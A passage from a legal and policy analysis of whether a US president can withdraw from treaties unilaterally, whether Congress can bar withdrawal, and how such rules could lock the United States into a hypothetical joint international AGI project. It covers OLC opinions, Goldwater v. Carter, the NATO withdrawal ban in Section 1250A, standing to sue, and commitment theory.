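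Many of these treaties were minor. OLC's 2018 opinion lists tax treaties with Malta and Sweden, a commercial convention with Cuba and an agreement on tuna fishing in the South Pacific. Congress may say nothing about the end of a tax treaty with Malta because it doesn't care, so its silence is weak evidence about an agreement that its members had fought for. But some of the other treaties mattered a great deal. The Taiwan treaty committed the United States to defend another government, and in 2001 George W. Bush announced that the United States would leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, a central arms control agreement with Moscow.

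Yoo also counts Abraham Lincoln among the presidents who ended treaties on their own, which is wrong or at least misleading. In 1864 Lincoln gave notice that the United States would leave an agreement with Britain on warships on the Great Lakes. As OLC recounts, the Senate argued fiercely about whether he had the power, Congress passed a resolution approving the notice, and the president then withdrew the notice before it took effect. The modern record is strong enough to support Yoo's case without Lincoln. Yoo can also use it to answer people who think that ending a treaty should take the same steps as making it. On that theory every withdrawal would need approval from two-thirds of the Senate, a rule the country has never consistently followed.

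This record supports a president's power to withdraw alone when Congress has said nothing. It doesn't show whether a president can withdraw when a law forbids it, because until 2019 Congress had apparently never passed a law to prevent or delay a withdrawal.

### Agreements that were never treaties

The agreement behind a joint AGI project might be a sole executive agreement rather than an Article II treaty. Bradley says nobody has ever seriously questioned that a president can leave a sole executive agreement.

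A president's power to leave congressional-executive agreements is more disputed. OLC concluded in 2018 that a president may withdraw from the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) without Congress's approval, but it first had to answer the objections that Congress had approved NAFTA by statute and that Congress has power over foreign commerce.

OLC answered that the agreement, which the president made with Canada and Mexico, is a separate legal instrument from the statute that approved it. A president who leaves the agreement does not repeal the statute, even if parts of the statute then stop applying. The subject of commerce has not stopped presidents from acting alone either. They have ended many commercial treaties that way, including one with Italy in 1936 and one with Nicaragua in 1985.

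OLC also found signs that Congress assumed the decision was the president's. The 1988 act approving an earlier free trade agreement with Canada required a report if the president decided *not* to use a certain right to end it. When Congress wanted a part in ending an agreement, it said so, as in a 1960 law on postal agreements with Canada and Mexico that let "the President or Congress" cancel the arrangement. Presidents had also already withdrawn the country from organisations it joined by statute. Gerald Ford gave notice to the International Labour Organization in 1975, although some members of Congress opposed leaving. Ronald Reagan did the same with UNESCO in 1983, as Trump did in 2017.

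Some scholars accepted that a president could leave an Article II treaty alone but thought NAFTA was different. Bradley (2018), in *Exiting Congressional-Executive Agreements*, replied that there is no persuasive reason to treat the two kinds of agreement differently. OLC relied heavily on that article, and Bradley now cites OLC's conclusion, so their shared view is weaker evidence than two independent opinions would be. Nobody tested the question in court, because Trump never gave notice of withdrawal and a new trade agreement replaced NAFTA in 2020.

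The 2018 opinion is also narrower than its result suggests, because OLC only presumed that Congress wanted the president to be free to use the exit clause, "at least absent evidence to the contrary". NAFTA's statute contained no such evidence, so OLC said in a footnote that it did not need to decide whether Congress could limit the president's power. One clear sentence restricting withdrawal in the founding statute of a joint AGI project would therefore have been enough to put the project outside this opinion. Less than two years later, however, OLC decided the question it had left open.

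### Open Skies and the claim that Congress cannot interfere

In 2019 the House Armed Services Committee wanted to bar the Pentagon from spending money on leaving the Treaty on Open Skies unless the administration certified certain facts. The Justice Department objected that this would be unconstitutional. Congress passed the milder 120-day rule instead, which required the secretaries of state and defence to tell four committees that leaving was in the country's security interests and that the administration had consulted the other members. Trump signed the bill that December but stated that he would comply only as far as his "exclusive constitutional authorities" allowed.

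In May 2020 a White House lawyer asked OLC whether the president could skip the wait, and OLC said he could. On 22 May the two secretaries made both required statements to congressional leaders and added that the notice would go out immediately. They cited Russian violations of the treaty and said waiting would harm national security.

If the administration had waited the 120 days, it could not have given notice before 19 September. The treaty's own six-month notice period would then have run until March 2021, when Biden was president and could have cancelled the notice. Because the administration did not wait, the United States left the treaty on 22 November 2020. Peter Jones, a former Canadian negotiator of the treaty, suggested that the other members "pause" it one minute before the deadline until Biden took office, but this did not happen (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Open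 Skies Treaty Withdrawal* (2020)).

The chairmen of two House committees wrote a letter, summarised by the American Society of International Law, calling the withdrawal a direct violation of the statute, but Congress as a whole took no formal action. OLC did not write down its reasons until September, and the public first saw them in December, by which time the treaty no longer bound the United States (Lawfare's *OLC Releases Opinions on the President's Obligations Related to NAFTA*).

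The Office of Legal Counsel's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) gives those reasons. OLC relied on *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law letting Americans born in Jerusalem list "Israel" as their birthplace in their passports. The Court held that the president alone decides which governments to recognise, partly because the country needs a single policy on the matter. OLC argued that leaving a treaty is the same kind of decision. It added that the 120-day rule governed only what the president's officials could tell other countries and when, not a subject that belongs to Congress, such as trade or war.

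OLC's main historical argument is that no treaty has ever stayed in force because Congress insisted on it against a president's wishes. That is true, but OLC also says it knows of no earlier attempt by Congress to prohibit or delay a withdrawal by law. If Congress never tried, its lack of success is weak evidence that it could not have succeeded.

The Congressional Research Service found no public claim before 2020 that the president has exclusive power to end treaties, though OLC lawyers had held that view privately for decades. In 1979 they advised that Congress could not, even by statute, require the president to get the Senate's approval before ending SALT II, a proposed arms treaty with the Soviet Union. In 1988 they wrote that the power belongs "exclusively" to the president. In 2020 a president used the claim to override a law for the first time.

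Bradley thinks Congress can limit the president's power to leave an agreement by statute, and the Senate can limit it when consenting to a treaty. Goldsmith thinks it "very far from certain" that the Supreme Court would side with OLC, which in his experience takes a broader view of presidential power than judges do. But he expects OLC to give the same advice again. OLC had not withdrawn its opinion by February 2026, and a president who wanted to leave a joint AGI project could rely on it without waiting for a court to rule.

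### Leaving a joint AGI project, step by step

Suppose the project is based on a treaty that lets members leave on a year's notice. The president decides to leave, and the secretary of state signs a letter notifying the other members. Under Article 67 of the Vienna Convention, other governments can presume that a head of state, head of government or foreign minister has the authority to sign such a letter. In OLC's view, nobody else in the American government has to agree.

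For a year after the president gives notice, the allies keep their votes and the limits on the model still apply, but the president can also cancel the withdrawal. Barack Obama's administration gave notice in 2016 that it would leave the South Pacific tuna treaty, negotiated further and then took the notice back, without asking Congress either time. A president could also give notice to demand better terms from the allies. If the president's term ended before the year was up, the successor could cancel the withdrawal, so a long notice period protects the allies best late in a presidency.

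The duties under the agreement and the allies' right to vote end when the year ends. Article 70 of the Vienna Convention preserves rights that arose while the treaty was in force, so the allies might still have a claim to their share of the project's property.

If the treaty had no exit clause, as in MacAskill's draft, a president could not argue that the Senate had approved one. The Restatement's rule would support withdrawal only if international law allowed it on some other ground. But OLC's position in 2020 does not depend on either argument. The office quoted with approval its earlier view that a president may "place the United States in breach of a treaty or even … terminate it". Leaving out the exit clause would give the allies a better legal complaint, but it would probably not stop the executive branch's lawyers from approving the withdrawal.

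A president cannot repeal statutes, however, and a joint project would need several, for such things as its budget, export controls and visas for foreign staff. Whether each statute still had effect after the president left the agreement would depend on its wording. NAFTA's statute gave many benefits to a "NAFTA country", defined as a country with which the agreement was in force, so those benefits would have lapsed on the day the United States left. Other parts would have stayed in effect, and Julian Ku, a law professor who agrees with Yoo about the president's power to leave, wrote in *Actually, President Trump CAN Unilaterally Withdraw the U.S. From NATO* (Opinio Juris, 2017) that ending all of NAFTA's effects in American law would have taken another statute.

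Congress could protect some of the project's rules by writing them into law. For example, it could forbid federal agencies to run any model trained to be loyal to one person, whether or not the United States remains a member. Leaving the agreement would not change that law. A law requiring the president to keep seeking the allies' consent would be much more open to constitutional challenge. Over the Open Skies Treaty, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel objected even to a duty to consult the other members, because it considered this diplomacy and therefore up to the president. The rules most likely to survive are therefore those that American officials and judges must enforce without any allied vote.

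Yoo accepts that Congress would also keep its control over money. In the 1980s, while Reagan was pursuing missile defence, Democrats in Congress made Pentagon funding conditional on continued compliance with the ABM Treaty. Congress could set similar conditions on funding for an AGI project that needed tens of billions of dollars a year for chips and electricity. The threat of losing that funding would be weaker once the government had a trained model and enough computers to run it.

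## The case that Congress can forbid withdrawal, and whether a court would enforce it

In late 2023, Congress barred the president from withdrawing the United States from the North Atlantic Treaty without approval from Congress or two-thirds of the Senate. According to the Congressional Research Service, this was apparently the first US law to prohibit a president from leaving a treaty unilaterally. A similar ban in the founding statute of a joint AGI project would restrain a president only if it is constitutional and someone can get a judge to enforce it. Lawyers who have studied the NATO ban tend to think that getting a case before a judge would be harder than showing that the ban is constitutional.

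### The constitutional case for Congress

The oldest evidence is the 1798 act declaring that four treaties with France no longer bound the United States. President John Adams signed it, and in 1801 Thomas Jefferson wrote that only an act of the legislature could rescind a treaty. Goldsmith suggests in Executive Functions that if Congress can order the end of a treaty, it may also be able to forbid the president from ending one.

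Many commentators treat the 1798 act as an anomaly. Congress has never again claimed to end a treaty without relying on the president to give notice. The act was also one of several measures for a limited war with France, and in 1856 the Senate Foreign Relations Committee described it as a use of the war power that set no general precedent. But in 1986, with no war involved, Congress ordered the secretary of state by law to end an air services agreement with South Africa as part of the sanctions against apartheid. Reagan's administration complained that the order was constitutionally doubtful but carried it out.

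For most of the nineteenth century, presidents gave notice of withdrawal from treaties after Congress, or occasionally the Senate alone, had authorised or instructed them to. In 1846 Congress authorised the president to end an agreement under which Britain and the United States jointly occupied the Oregon Territory. The secretary of state, James Buchanan, told the American envoy in London that Congress had "spoken their will" and that the envoy and the president had a duty to conform. In 1855 the Senate alone authorised President Franklin Pierce to end a commercial treaty with Denmark.

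Defenders of presidential power can reply that these presidents chose to cooperate and never conceded that they had to. The Supreme Court discounted similar evidence in 2015, in a case about the power to recognise foreign governments. Goldsmith has a good answer, taken from Bradley's research. In the nineteenth century the executive branch claimed an exclusive power to recognise governments, but not to end treaties.

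The Constitution also lets Congress pass all laws "necessary and proper" for carrying out its own powers and every other power of the federal government. Making treaties is one of those powers, so Goldsmith argues that Congress can regulate how the country leaves them. OLC did not discuss this clause in its 2020 opinion on the Open Skies Treaty. It did reply to a related argument, saying that Congress can pass laws to put a treaty into effect at home but can't use that power to direct the president's diplomacy. This reply would be weaker for an AGI project than for surveillance flights, because the project would involve public spending, foreign commerce and possibly the armed forces, all of which the Constitution assigns at least partly to Congress.

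Harold Koh, a Yale law professor and former legal adviser to the State Department, goes further in *Presidential Power to Terminate International Agreements* (2018). He proposes a "mirror principle", under which leaving an agreement should, except in unusual circumstances, require the same degree of legislative approval as joining it did. A president could then end a true sole executive agreement alone, but could not exclude Congress from a decision to leave a treaty or a congressional-executive agreement. Koh would also give Congress a say in leaving the Paris climate agreement. Although Congress never voted on it, in Koh's view Congress had known of and supported climate diplomacy in a way that authorised presidents to make such agreements but not to leave them.

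The usual objection is that presidents have left dozens of treaties without anyone's approval. Koh calls this practice a "thin reed", since most of it came after the Supreme Court declined to decide a case in 1979. Another objection to the symmetry is that joining a treaty already favours the president, so leaving might too. Congress can pass a statute over the president's veto, but nobody can make the United States join a treaty that the president refuses to ratify.

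Koh's mirror principle would require approval for withdrawal even when Congress had passed no law on the subject. A ban like the NATO one doesn't need a rule that broad. How much the principle would help a joint AGI project would also depend on how the president made the agreement. It would help little if the project rested on a sole executive agreement or on a declaration like those the United States has signed on AI so far.

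### What the NATO ban requires

The ban is Section 1250A of the defence authorisation act for 2024. It grew out of a bill by senators Tim Kaine, a Democrat, and Marco Rubio, a Republican. In *Kaine & Rubio Introduce Bipartisan Bill*, published by Kaine's office, Rubio called for Congress to rigorously debate any decision to leave. In 2025 he became Trump's secretary of state, the official who would normally send the notice of withdrawal.

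Section 1250A has four main requirements:

- The president "shall not suspend, terminate, denounce, or withdraw" the United States from the treaty unless two-thirds of the senators present consent or Congress passes an act allowing it.
- No federal money may support, "directly or indirectly", any official's decision to do one of those things.
- The president must consult the foreign affairs committees of both houses about any initiative to leave.
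- The president must tell those committees of any deliberation or decision as soon as possible, and at least 180 days before acting.

The treaty itself requires a year's notice to the other members. A president who followed both rules would need about 18 months to leave, even with approval.

Scott Anderson, a lawyer at the Brookings Institution, first proposed the approach behind this law. His article *What Congress Has Done—and What It Still Needs to Do—to Protect NATO* (Anderson, 2024) explains that the law's four verbs are technical terms for ways of leaving or suspending a treaty, and that the law ties their meaning to the Vienna Convention. They do not cover a president who stays in the alliance but declines to defend it.

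The Senate's version would also have authorised in advance a lawsuit on Congress's behalf if a president withdrew anyway. Negotiators removed that clause when the two houses reconciled their bills, apparently because the House wanted it out. Some House members had wanted something similar. That September, the Office of Rep. Jennifer McClellan (2023) announced a resolution that would have let both houses hire lawyers to defend Congress's authority in court.

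Later bills have tried to fill the gap. The U.S. House of Representatives' *NATO Edge Act* (2025) would let each chamber's lawyers sue in any federal court with jurisdiction to oppose an unapproved withdrawal. But the chamber would first have to pass a resolution, presumably after the president had acted, and the bill's amendment would expire in September 2033.

Representatives Jimmy Panetta, a Democrat, and Joe Wilson, a Republican, introduced the NATO Shield Act on 24 September 2026. It would require the president to consult Congress within 72 hours of considering withdrawal and to submit a report on the legal basis, strategy and likely consequences (Raufoglu, 2026, *As Russia Tests Western Alliance, US Lawmakers Push ‘NATO Shield’ Bill*). Any step towards withdrawal would lapse after 30 days unless Congress approved it, so an unapproved notice would end in American law long before the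 exit took effect. The bill would also bar spending on an unapproved withdrawal and speed up court review. It describes leaving NATO as a decision about war, probably because the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war.

The bill does not appear to have advanced since September. Unless both houses pass it before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to introduce it again.

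### Goldwater v. Carter

The only treaty withdrawal case to reach the Supreme Court arose from an announcement by President Carter on 15 December 1978. He said the United States would recognise the People's Republic of China and would end its 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan on 1 January 1980. Earlier in 1978, Congress had passed a provision urging the president to consult it before any change of policy that affected the treaty, but the provision expressed only "the sense of the Congress" and did not forbid withdrawal.

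Senator Barry Goldwater sued along with six other senators and eight members of the House. In October 1979 a federal district judge ruled for them, holding that the notice could take effect only with the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or a majority of both houses. The Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit heard the case on 13 November and reversed the decision 17 days later. It held that Carter had the authority to end this particular treaty according to its terms.

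With the deadline two and a half weeks away, the Supreme Court ordered the lower courts to dismiss the case without hearing oral argument. Six justices voted for that result, but no majority agreed on a reason. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for four of them, thought the case raised a political question, one that courts leave to Congress and the president. The Constitution has no provision on ending treaties, and different treaties might call for different procedures, so he saw no legal standard for judges to apply. He added that the case involved foreign relations and a promise to defend another government by force. Justice Thurgood Marshall agreed with the dismissal without giving a reason.

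Justice Lewis Powell supplied the other vote, on a ground that matters for any later statute. He thought judges could interpret the Constitution on this point, but that the dispute had reached them too early. Several senators had introduced resolutions objecting to Carter's decision, but Congress as a whole had taken no formal action against it. If Congress had done so, Powell wrote, "it would be the duty of this Court to resolve the issue".

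The three remaining justices opposed the dismissal. Justice William Brennan would have upheld Carter's decision because it followed from recognising Beijing, which he considered the president's choice alone. Justices Harry Blackmun and Byron White wanted a full hearing.

The Supreme Court also set aside the appeals court's ruling in Carter's favour, so the case left no precedent that presidents may end treaties alone. Koh complains that executive branch lawyers have read it as one anyway. They had little need for a precedent, because several lower courts adopted Rehnquist's reasoning and dismissed later challenges.

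*Kucinich v. Bush* (2002) is the best known of these. Representative Dennis Kucinich and about 30 colleagues asked a federal court in Washington to declare George W. Bush's withdrawal from the ABM Treaty unconstitutional. The judge dismissed the suit because the members had suffered no personal injury and because the dispute was a political question. The treaty had ended six months earlier. Congress had not passed a law against that withdrawal either, so Powell's ground for dismissal would also have applied.

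### What changes when Congress has passed a ban

American courts usually assess presidential power using a framework from Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the case in which the Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War. Jackson wrote that a president's powers "are not fixed but fluctuate" depending on what Congress has done.

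| What Congress has done | The president's power | A withdrawal that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised the action | At its greatest, and courts strongly presume that the action is valid | The Oregon agreement with Britain, 1846 |
| Neither authorised nor forbidden it | In a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on events more than legal theory | The ABM Treaty, 2002 |
| Forbidden it | At its "lowest ebb", and valid only if the Constitution gives the power to the president exclusively | Leaving NATO in defiance of Section 1250A |

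Nearly all the modern withdrawals that presidents cite as precedents happened while Congress was silent. A president who defied a ban would have to prove that the power to withdraw belongs to the president alone, and Justice Jackson, in his Youngstown concurrence, wanted courts to treat such claims with caution.

A ban also makes it harder for judges to avoid the case. In *Zivotofsky v. Clinton* (2012), the family of an American boy born in Jerusalem wanted his passport to list Israel as his birthplace. A statute gave them that right, but the State Department refused, and two lower courts called the dispute a political question. The Supreme Court disagreed, with eight justices voting to send the case back. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that judges had to decide what the statute meant and whether it was constitutional, "a familiar judicial exercise", and were not being asked to set American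 policy on Jerusalem.

Koh points out that Roberts also applied a narrower test than courts had used before. Under an older ruling, judges could consider six factors, among them whether a decision might embarrass the government abroad. Roberts asked only whether the Constitution gives the issue to another branch and whether judges have workable standards for deciding it. The Constitution doesn't assign the power to leave treaties to any branch, and judges can examine its text and history as they did with passports.

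A suit under Section 1250A would require a court to do much the same thing, and the ban would satisfy Powell's condition that Congress must have taken a position. Government lawyers could still quote Rehnquist's remark about promises to use force, which fits NATO exactly. They could also argue that the passport statute gave the Zivotofsky family a right of their own, while Section 1250A gives private people no rights. Still, the political-question defence looks much weaker when there is a statute.

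The courts heard the family's case, but the family lost in *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015), the ruling on recognising governments that OLC relied on when it considered the Open Skies Treaty. It was apparently the first time the Court had upheld a president's action against the will of Congress, the situation in which Justice Jackson said presidential power is at its "lowest ebb".

But the Court also refused to accept the government's broader claim to exclusive control over diplomatic relations, and OLC needs something close to that claim. The Court wrote that a president is still subject to "the ordinary controls and checks of Congress" in foreign affairs. The Constitution also gives the Senate a part in making treaties, while it gives Congress no comparable part in recognising governments. In OLC's favour, the Court said in *Trump v. United States* (2024), its ruling on criminal immunity, that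 some powers belong exclusively to the president even though the Constitution doesn't mention them.

Anderson thinks the government would have a much harder time defending its position in court than OLC acknowledges in its opinion, and says a panel of scholars and practitioners broadly agreed in 2019 about an earlier version of the ban. That seems right, though the Supreme Court has recently favoured presidents over Congress on the removal of officials and could easily side with the president here too.

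### Who could sue

To sue in federal court, a plaintiff must have standing, which requires a concrete personal injury that the defendant's action caused and a court can remedy. An interest in having the government obey the law doesn't count, because everyone shares it. Anderson suggests that some members of the armed forces, or Americans with relatives in Europe, might have standing to challenge an exit from NATO, but thinks this is far from certain. Goldsmith, in Executive Functions, finds it hard to imagine any individual who would qualify. If nobody has standing, the courts can't stop a withdrawal, even if it is unconstitutional.

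The withdrawal from the UN climate convention shows the same difficulty. In 2018 Koh thought coastal states and landowners could challenge an exit from the Paris Agreement, because the Supreme Court had let Massachusetts sue over rising seas in 2007. By January 2026 he was more cautious. "Everybody is harmed by climate change", he told Schonhardt (2026), in *Trump erased the Senate’s 1992 vote on a climate treaty*, so it is hard for any one person to claim an unusual harm. The convention also sets no specific duty to cut emissions, which makes it harder to trace a particular flood to the American withdrawal. Bradley expected that even if someone had standing, the courts would call the dispute a political question or rule for Trump.

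Nobody appears to have sued over that withdrawal by early December 2026. There is still time to sue, since the exit takes effect only in 2027 (EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026)). But a suit would be weaker than one over NATO, because Congress has not banned leaving the convention.

Congress itself has a more obvious injury, because a president who ignored Section 1250A would be taking away a vote that the law reserves for Congress or the Senate. Individual members usually cannot sue over this. The Supreme Court held in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997) that they share the injury with the whole institution, but it left an exception for legislators whose votes would have decided the matter and were in effect ignored. Anderson notes that if the Constitution required two-thirds of the Senate to approve every exit, 34 senators could block one and might therefore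 have standing. Section 1250A makes that argument difficult because it also lets Congress approve an exit by an ordinary act, which 34 senators could not necessarily stop.

A whole chamber has better prospects, especially if it has voted to sue, and the funding bar helps its case. Under earlier decisions of the District of Columbia Circuit, Congress cannot sue merely because a president has exceeded the powers a statute gives. But in 2020, in a dispute over money for Trump's border wall, a panel of that court held that a president who spends money against Congress's instructions injures each chamber separately. The Supreme Court vacated the ruling in 2021 for unrelated reasons, so it no longer has legal force. Anderson still thinks it is a fair guide to how the D.C. Circuit would treat a suit over NATO.

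If a chamber waits to vote on a suit until a president has announced a withdrawal, a majority from the president's party may not want to challenge it. The Senate could avoid this by authorising a suit now, in a standing order that would carry over from one Congress to the next until the Senate changed it. The House would have to renew its authorisation every two years, because it starts afresh with each Congress. The two chambers could also act together through a concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature. Neither chamber seems to have taken any of these steps for NATO.

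If courts would not enforce a ban on withdrawal, Congress would have to rely on its ordinary powers, such as cutting funds, blocking nominations and impeachment. It could also preserve some of a treaty's substance by statute. After Carter ended the defence treaty with Taiwan, Congress passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which commits the United States to supplying the island with arms for its defence.

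### Analysis: a statute for a joint AGI project

No court has tested a ban on withdrawal, so what would work for a joint AGI project is a matter of judgement. The obvious approach is to start from the NATO law and fill its gaps.

If the project were based on an Article II treaty, the Senate could consent on the condition that the president get Congress's approval before withdrawing. A president who then ratified the treaty would accept that condition, and OLC could no longer argue that the Senate had silently agreed to let the president withdraw alone. Congress could put the same condition in the act approving a congressional-executive agreement. In either case, the negotiators could add a matching rule to the agreement itself, so that a withdrawal notice counted only if the country's legislature had approved it. Allies would then have grounds under international law to reject a notice the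 president sent alone. Section 1250A does not give them those grounds. The European Union's treaties have a milder version of this rule, under which a member decides to leave "in accordance with its own constitutional requirements".

An express ban would still be necessary, partly because under Justice Jackson's framework the president's power is weakest when he acts against Congress's will. The ban should apply whatever legal form the agreement takes, and it should cover ending participation in practice as well as the four formal steps in Section 1250A. It should also require Congress's approval before the American representative votes to amend the exit rules. Otherwise a president might use the large US share of the votes to make leaving easier and then leave under the new terms.

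The funding bar could constrain a president much more with an AGI project than with NATO. Sending a notice to the NATO allies costs almost nothing, so a president might claim to have spent no forbidden money. Running an AGI system, however, takes many computers and a great deal of electricity. Congress could forbid agencies to spend anything on operating the project's models after an unapproved withdrawal, except to store them safely or shut them down. Such a ban would use Congress's strongest power, its control over spending, and a violation would continue for as long as the system ran. It can be a crime for officials to knowingly spend money that Congress has not provided, but the Justice Department has apparently never prosecuted anyone for it, and a president could pardon them.

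The founding statute should authorize Congress as a whole, and each chamber separately, to sue, rather than leaving that to a later vote. A Senate standing order should serve as a backup. The statute should also set a timetable for the litigation. *Goldwater* reached the Supreme Court in about a year only because the judges hurried, while the Zivotofsky family sued in 2003 and got a final answer in 2015. Congress could send any challenge to a special three-judge panel with a direct appeal to the Supreme Court, as it has done for some other disputes. It could also forbid the government to move models or remove foreign staff until the case was over.

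Congress could enact these limits only with a president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. A president eager to start the project might accept limits that would mostly bind successors, as Joe Biden did when he signed Section 1250A a year before Trump won another term. A later Congress could repeal the limits. A majority loyal to a later president could also tell Congress's lawyers to drop the case, which is a good reason to want plaintiffs who are independent of Congress.

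### Analysis: investors, contractors and the remedy

A joint AGI project could create such plaintiffs. Under MacAskill's proposal, companies and individuals could buy equity in the project, and the project would hire a company to develop its models. Suppose a pension fund had invested $500 million and the United States left, keeping the half of the project's computers that were on its territory. The fund could show a financial loss that most Americans did not share. A builder with an unfinished data centre, or a foreign engineer whose visa depended on the project, could also show a particular loss. Few people could show a similar loss if the United States left NATO, though the Congressional Research Service suggests that people who rely on NATO visas, or companies that use simplified export rules for NATO countries, might try to sue.

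The injury therefore looks fairly easy to prove. Plaintiffs would also need a legal right to challenge the withdrawal, which Congress could create by stating that investors and contractors may sue to enforce the ban. A statutory right helps establish standing, but since *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) the Supreme Court has insisted on a real harm as well. An investor who had lost money would meet that requirement, though a judge might be more sceptical of someone who had bought a single share in order to sue.

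It would be much harder to get an order that kept the United States in the project, because contractors and investors who won in court would normally get money instead. Large contract claims against the federal government go to the Court of Federal Claims, which mostly awards money. The government can usually cancel its contracts for convenience, paying for the work done and some costs of stopping but not for the contractor's expected future profits. In two emergency rulings in 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that people who had lost federal grants had to seek their money in the Court of Federal Claims rather than ask a federal district court to restore the grants. Investors might also argue that the government had taken their property by keeping the computers, but the constitutional remedy for a taking is normally compensation.

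Even compensation for investors is uncertain, because by statute the Court of Federal Claims cannot hear claims that grow out of a treaty unless Congress provides otherwise. Unless Congress waived that rule for the project, the government could argue that an investor's rights depended on the founding treaty and that the court had no power to hear the case.

The builder's remedies would depend largely on who signed its contract. If the project were a separate international body and hired the builder itself, the builder would have no contract with the US government and probably no claim to damages from it. But the builder could more plausibly ask an ordinary federal court to enforce the ban on withdrawal, because its suit would not be a contract claim in substance. Drafters who cared more about keeping the United States in than about compensation should have the project sign the contracts and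 give its contractors a right to seek an injunction.

Courts in other countries have intervened in treaty withdrawals. In 2017, in a case brought by a private citizen, Gina Miller, the UK Supreme Court held that ministers needed an act of Parliament before they could give notice of leaving the European Union. A month later, a South African court ordered the government to revoke its notice of leaving the International Criminal Court because parliament had not approved it, and the government complied. International law allowed the revocation, since a state can normally revoke a notice before it takes effect.

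An American judge could do something similar by declaring the notice invalid in US law or by ordering the secretary of state to retract it. Judges are very reluctant to issue orders to a president personally, but they often issue them to other officials. An order to retract the notice would still provoke the objection that only the president speaks for the country abroad. A declaration, or an order against spending money on the withdrawal, would be less intrusive and therefore more likely.

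The Congressional Research Service doubts that even an injunction against withdrawing from NATO could compel a president to honour the duty to defend allies. An AGI project would have the same problem if the president claimed to be acting as commander in chief when using the models. A judge might rule that the United States was still a member of the project but decline to make the White House wait for the allies' votes.

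Investors and contractors might also settle. A president who wanted the computers could buy out American shareholders at a good price and offer the builder a larger Pentagon contract. Allied pension funds and equipment makers would be harder to win over, especially if their own governments wanted the case to continue, so they would probably be more dependable plaintiffs.

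## The case for making withdrawal expensive

Even if Congress banned withdrawal, a court might decline to hear the case or rule too late. Another approach is to make leaving a joint AGI project a bad deal for the United States. This approach assumes that a government keeps a promise only while it would lose more than it would gain by breaking it. The allies could increase what the United States would lose through the terms of the agreement and through their control of things the project needs, most importantly parts of the chip supply.

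### Why a government might tie its own hands

The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, explained why a party can gain by giving up some of its freedom. Companies, for example, benefit from their legal "right" to be sued, because people would have little reason to lend to a company or sign contracts with it if they couldn't sue it. A president who wants allied money, scientists and chips for an AGI project similarly needs the allies' trust. The allies know that a later president could leave, so they will probably contribute less unless the United States makes leaving unattractive in advance.

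Many agreements have no court to enforce them. Schelling thought they hold because each side expects to make further agreements, which cheating now would put at risk. This kind of trust is easier to build in small steps. If two people each promise to give the Red Cross a million dollars if the other does too, they can pay in small instalments, so that neither ever gains much by stopping. The partners in a joint project could hand over money, chips and research in the same way. But instalments work only if no single one is worth far more than the rest, and the first working AGI system might be worth more than everything handed over before it.

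Businesses face the same difficulty. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), the economist Oliver Williamson argued that believable promises usually come with investments that a company cannot reverse or easily use elsewhere. The two sides also give each other safeguards, which he compared to hostages. A chip designer that pays for a production line able to make only its own chips has a good reason to keep buying from that factory. A hostage works best when the giver values it highly and the holder does not, because a holder that values it is tempted to keep it. By that standard, American-owned AI computers in Germany would be a poor hostage, because the German government would very much like to have them.

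A large upfront investment would not necessarily stop a later president from withdrawing. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, the political scientist James Fearon (1997) distinguished between leaders who sink costs, by paying for something at the start, and leaders who tie their hands, by arranging to suffer later if they break their word. If the United States spent $100 billion on the project's data centres, the allies would know it was serious. But the money would be gone whether a later president stayed or left, so having spent it would not discourage leaving. Data centres on American soil would even make leaving easier.

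Penalties can be bargained away too. In Schelling's example, a house buyer makes a binding bet with a third person that he will pay no more than $16,000, or else forfeit $5,000. The seller can then offer the third person a modest sum to cancel the bet. Schelling called money that merely changes hands in this way a "transfer cost". If the United States forfeited its shares in an AGI project to the other members, Washington could demand them back as a condition of keeping troops in Germany or South Korea. If the allies instead stopped delivering chips, the loss would be real, because no later deal could recover the lost time.

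### How treaties usually handle exit

Most treaties make leaving easy. The political scientist Barbara Koremenos (2016) studied a random sample of agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security. In *Escape clauses and withdrawal clauses*, she reports that 70% have a withdrawal clause and 19% have an escape clause, which lets a member suspend some of its duties without leaving. Only 13, about 6%, have no withdrawal clause, escape clause or end date. The opening chapter of the same book, *(Re)discovering the continent*, adds that the typical agreement lasts for a limited time, as do over 80% of the economic ones. Koremenos notes that this seems to contradict the idea that governments make their promises believable by limiting their own options. In her view, well-designed ways out help keep agreements stable, because governments will not sign something that might trap them.

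Governments leave treaties fairly regularly, but far less often than they join them. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the law professor Laurence Helfer counted 1,547 exits from multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2004, against 32,021 ratifications. Of 5,416 such treaties concluded after 1945, only 191 had lost any members. These figures do not show that exit clauses kept governments from leaving, since most treaties require little of their members and give them little reason to leave.

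Helfer also explains why a state usually loses less by leaving a treaty than by breaking its rules. The treaty's tribunal and penalties do not apply to a state that leaves by the agreed procedure. Outside trade, few treaties can credibly threaten to fine a member anyway. Negotiators could make the terms stricter, but then some governments would refuse to join, and others would join and break the rules when they became too burdensome. A president who could not accept the exit penalty might stay in the project and ignore the allies' votes.

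Members have also withdrawn from organisations that gave them no right to leave. Indonesia left the United Nations in 1965, and the Soviet Union and its allies left the World Health Organization in the 1950s. All of them returned within a few years, and they often paid part of the dues they had missed. That record is mildly encouraging for most organisations, but a few years' absence when AGI arrives could make the project pointless.

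Making withdrawal damaging to the United States would also help the allies resist threats to leave, which governments sometimes use to get their way. The United States used this tactic against the International Labour Organization and UNESCO, and rejoined each after the organization had changed its behaviour. An American threat to leave the AGI project would be less convincing if everyone could see that leaving would badly hurt the United States.

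That is also a reason for American negotiators to refuse such terms. *Power, Exit Costs, and Renegotiation in International Law* (Meyer, 2010) treats low exit costs as one of the concessions states make to reach agreement with a rising power. If the United States expected AGI to increase its lead, it would be such a power and would probably ask for terms that made withdrawal easy.

### Terms that delay an exit

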